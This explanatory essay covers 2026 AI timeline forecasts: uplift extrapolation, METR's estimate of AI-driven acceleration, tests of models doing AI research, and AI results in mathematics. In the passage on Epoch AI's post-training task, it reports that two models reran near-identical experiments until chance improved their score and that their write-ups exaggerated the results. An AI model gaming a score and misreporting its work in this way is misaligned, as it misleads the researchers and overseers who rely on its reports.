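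In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and 20 for an Automated Coder:

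- (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, which is 4.25 doublings
- 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months, or May 2028

Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about than task length is, but it is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4. The formula gives spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and September 2027 with a starting value of 4.

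The group found that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the model uses each measure only to set the effective compute required, then applies the same projection of effective compute growth to all three.

The forecast dates have moved several times. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for newly tested models.

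| Forecast published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All forecasters: 2027 |

The last milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is harder than the others. A company that reached it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The dates given since August assume that companies go as fast as they can.

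A METR report on Anthropic changed the forecast in November. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November.

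If METR is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, which is much more direct evidence than a benchmark score. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and outsiders have seen only a heavily redacted version of the report. The forecasters' view has also changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. By November, they judged that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

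### Can AI do AI research?

These forecasts still need a bridge assumption, but a smaller one than Moravec's or the Direct Approach's, because METR's tasks are already pieces of skilled work. The forecaster has to assume that success on work a program can check will carry over to work that needs judgement, and that AI able to do long tasks will transform the economy. AI research is a good test of the first assumption, because the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate research before most other work.

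In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting the best training text from a large pool. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

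Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got results as good as the experts' with 2.3 times less computing (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Computing efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated.

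More reasoning at run time may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

Their tasks come with a quick, accurate score, which real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas and found that every component was already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of new ideas reflects which approaches score well within 40 hours as much as it reflects the models' abilities.

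*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI task that did call for a new idea. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a better way of training a language model after pretraining. It compared their results with those of SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

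Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated the results. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training did better but still didn't match it, which suggests that both having an idea and carrying it out were difficult. This is only one task, though, and SDPO is a published success that most human researchers wouldn't have matched with the same time and computing.

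The two results are compatible. Models can now search efficiently for improvements when a score measures their progress, but they have not shown they can reliably invent a new method. Models also showed weaknesses in other tests of judgement in 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

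AI's own judgement may matter less if people supply theirs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal before it can replace a researcher.

### The year's results in mathematics

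AI can have new ideas. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. Among its top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so most of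 AI's work wasn't just searching for an exception.

Time horizon can't measure such achievements, because METR needs to know how long a task takes people, and nobody had ever proved the Riemann hypothesis. If AI were limited by how difficult tasks are for humans, it should have failed at these problems long before it failed at designing a useful evaluation.

Ease of checking explains the difference better. A proof is right or wrong however strange the argument, and a computer can reject thousands of failed attempts with little computation. Developers can also use such checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. In machine-learning research, a better score may be luck, as it was for Fable 5, and it may take months to notice that a question was poorly chosen. A forecaster who extrapolates from mathematics or programming to all intellectual work assumes that AI will become good at tasks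 with slow or unclear feedback soon after it masters tasks that can be checked quickly.

Some abilities may carry over, since the acceleration METR reported at Anthropic would be hard to explain if none did. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that even an AI that could do all of a researcher's thinking might have to wait for computing or for data from real-world experiments. An AI with a one-year horizon wouldn't make a year-long clinical trial finish sooner. How long it takes to transform the economy after AI reaches a given horizon therefore depends partly on how much of the world's work consists of such waiting, which METR's tasks don't measure.
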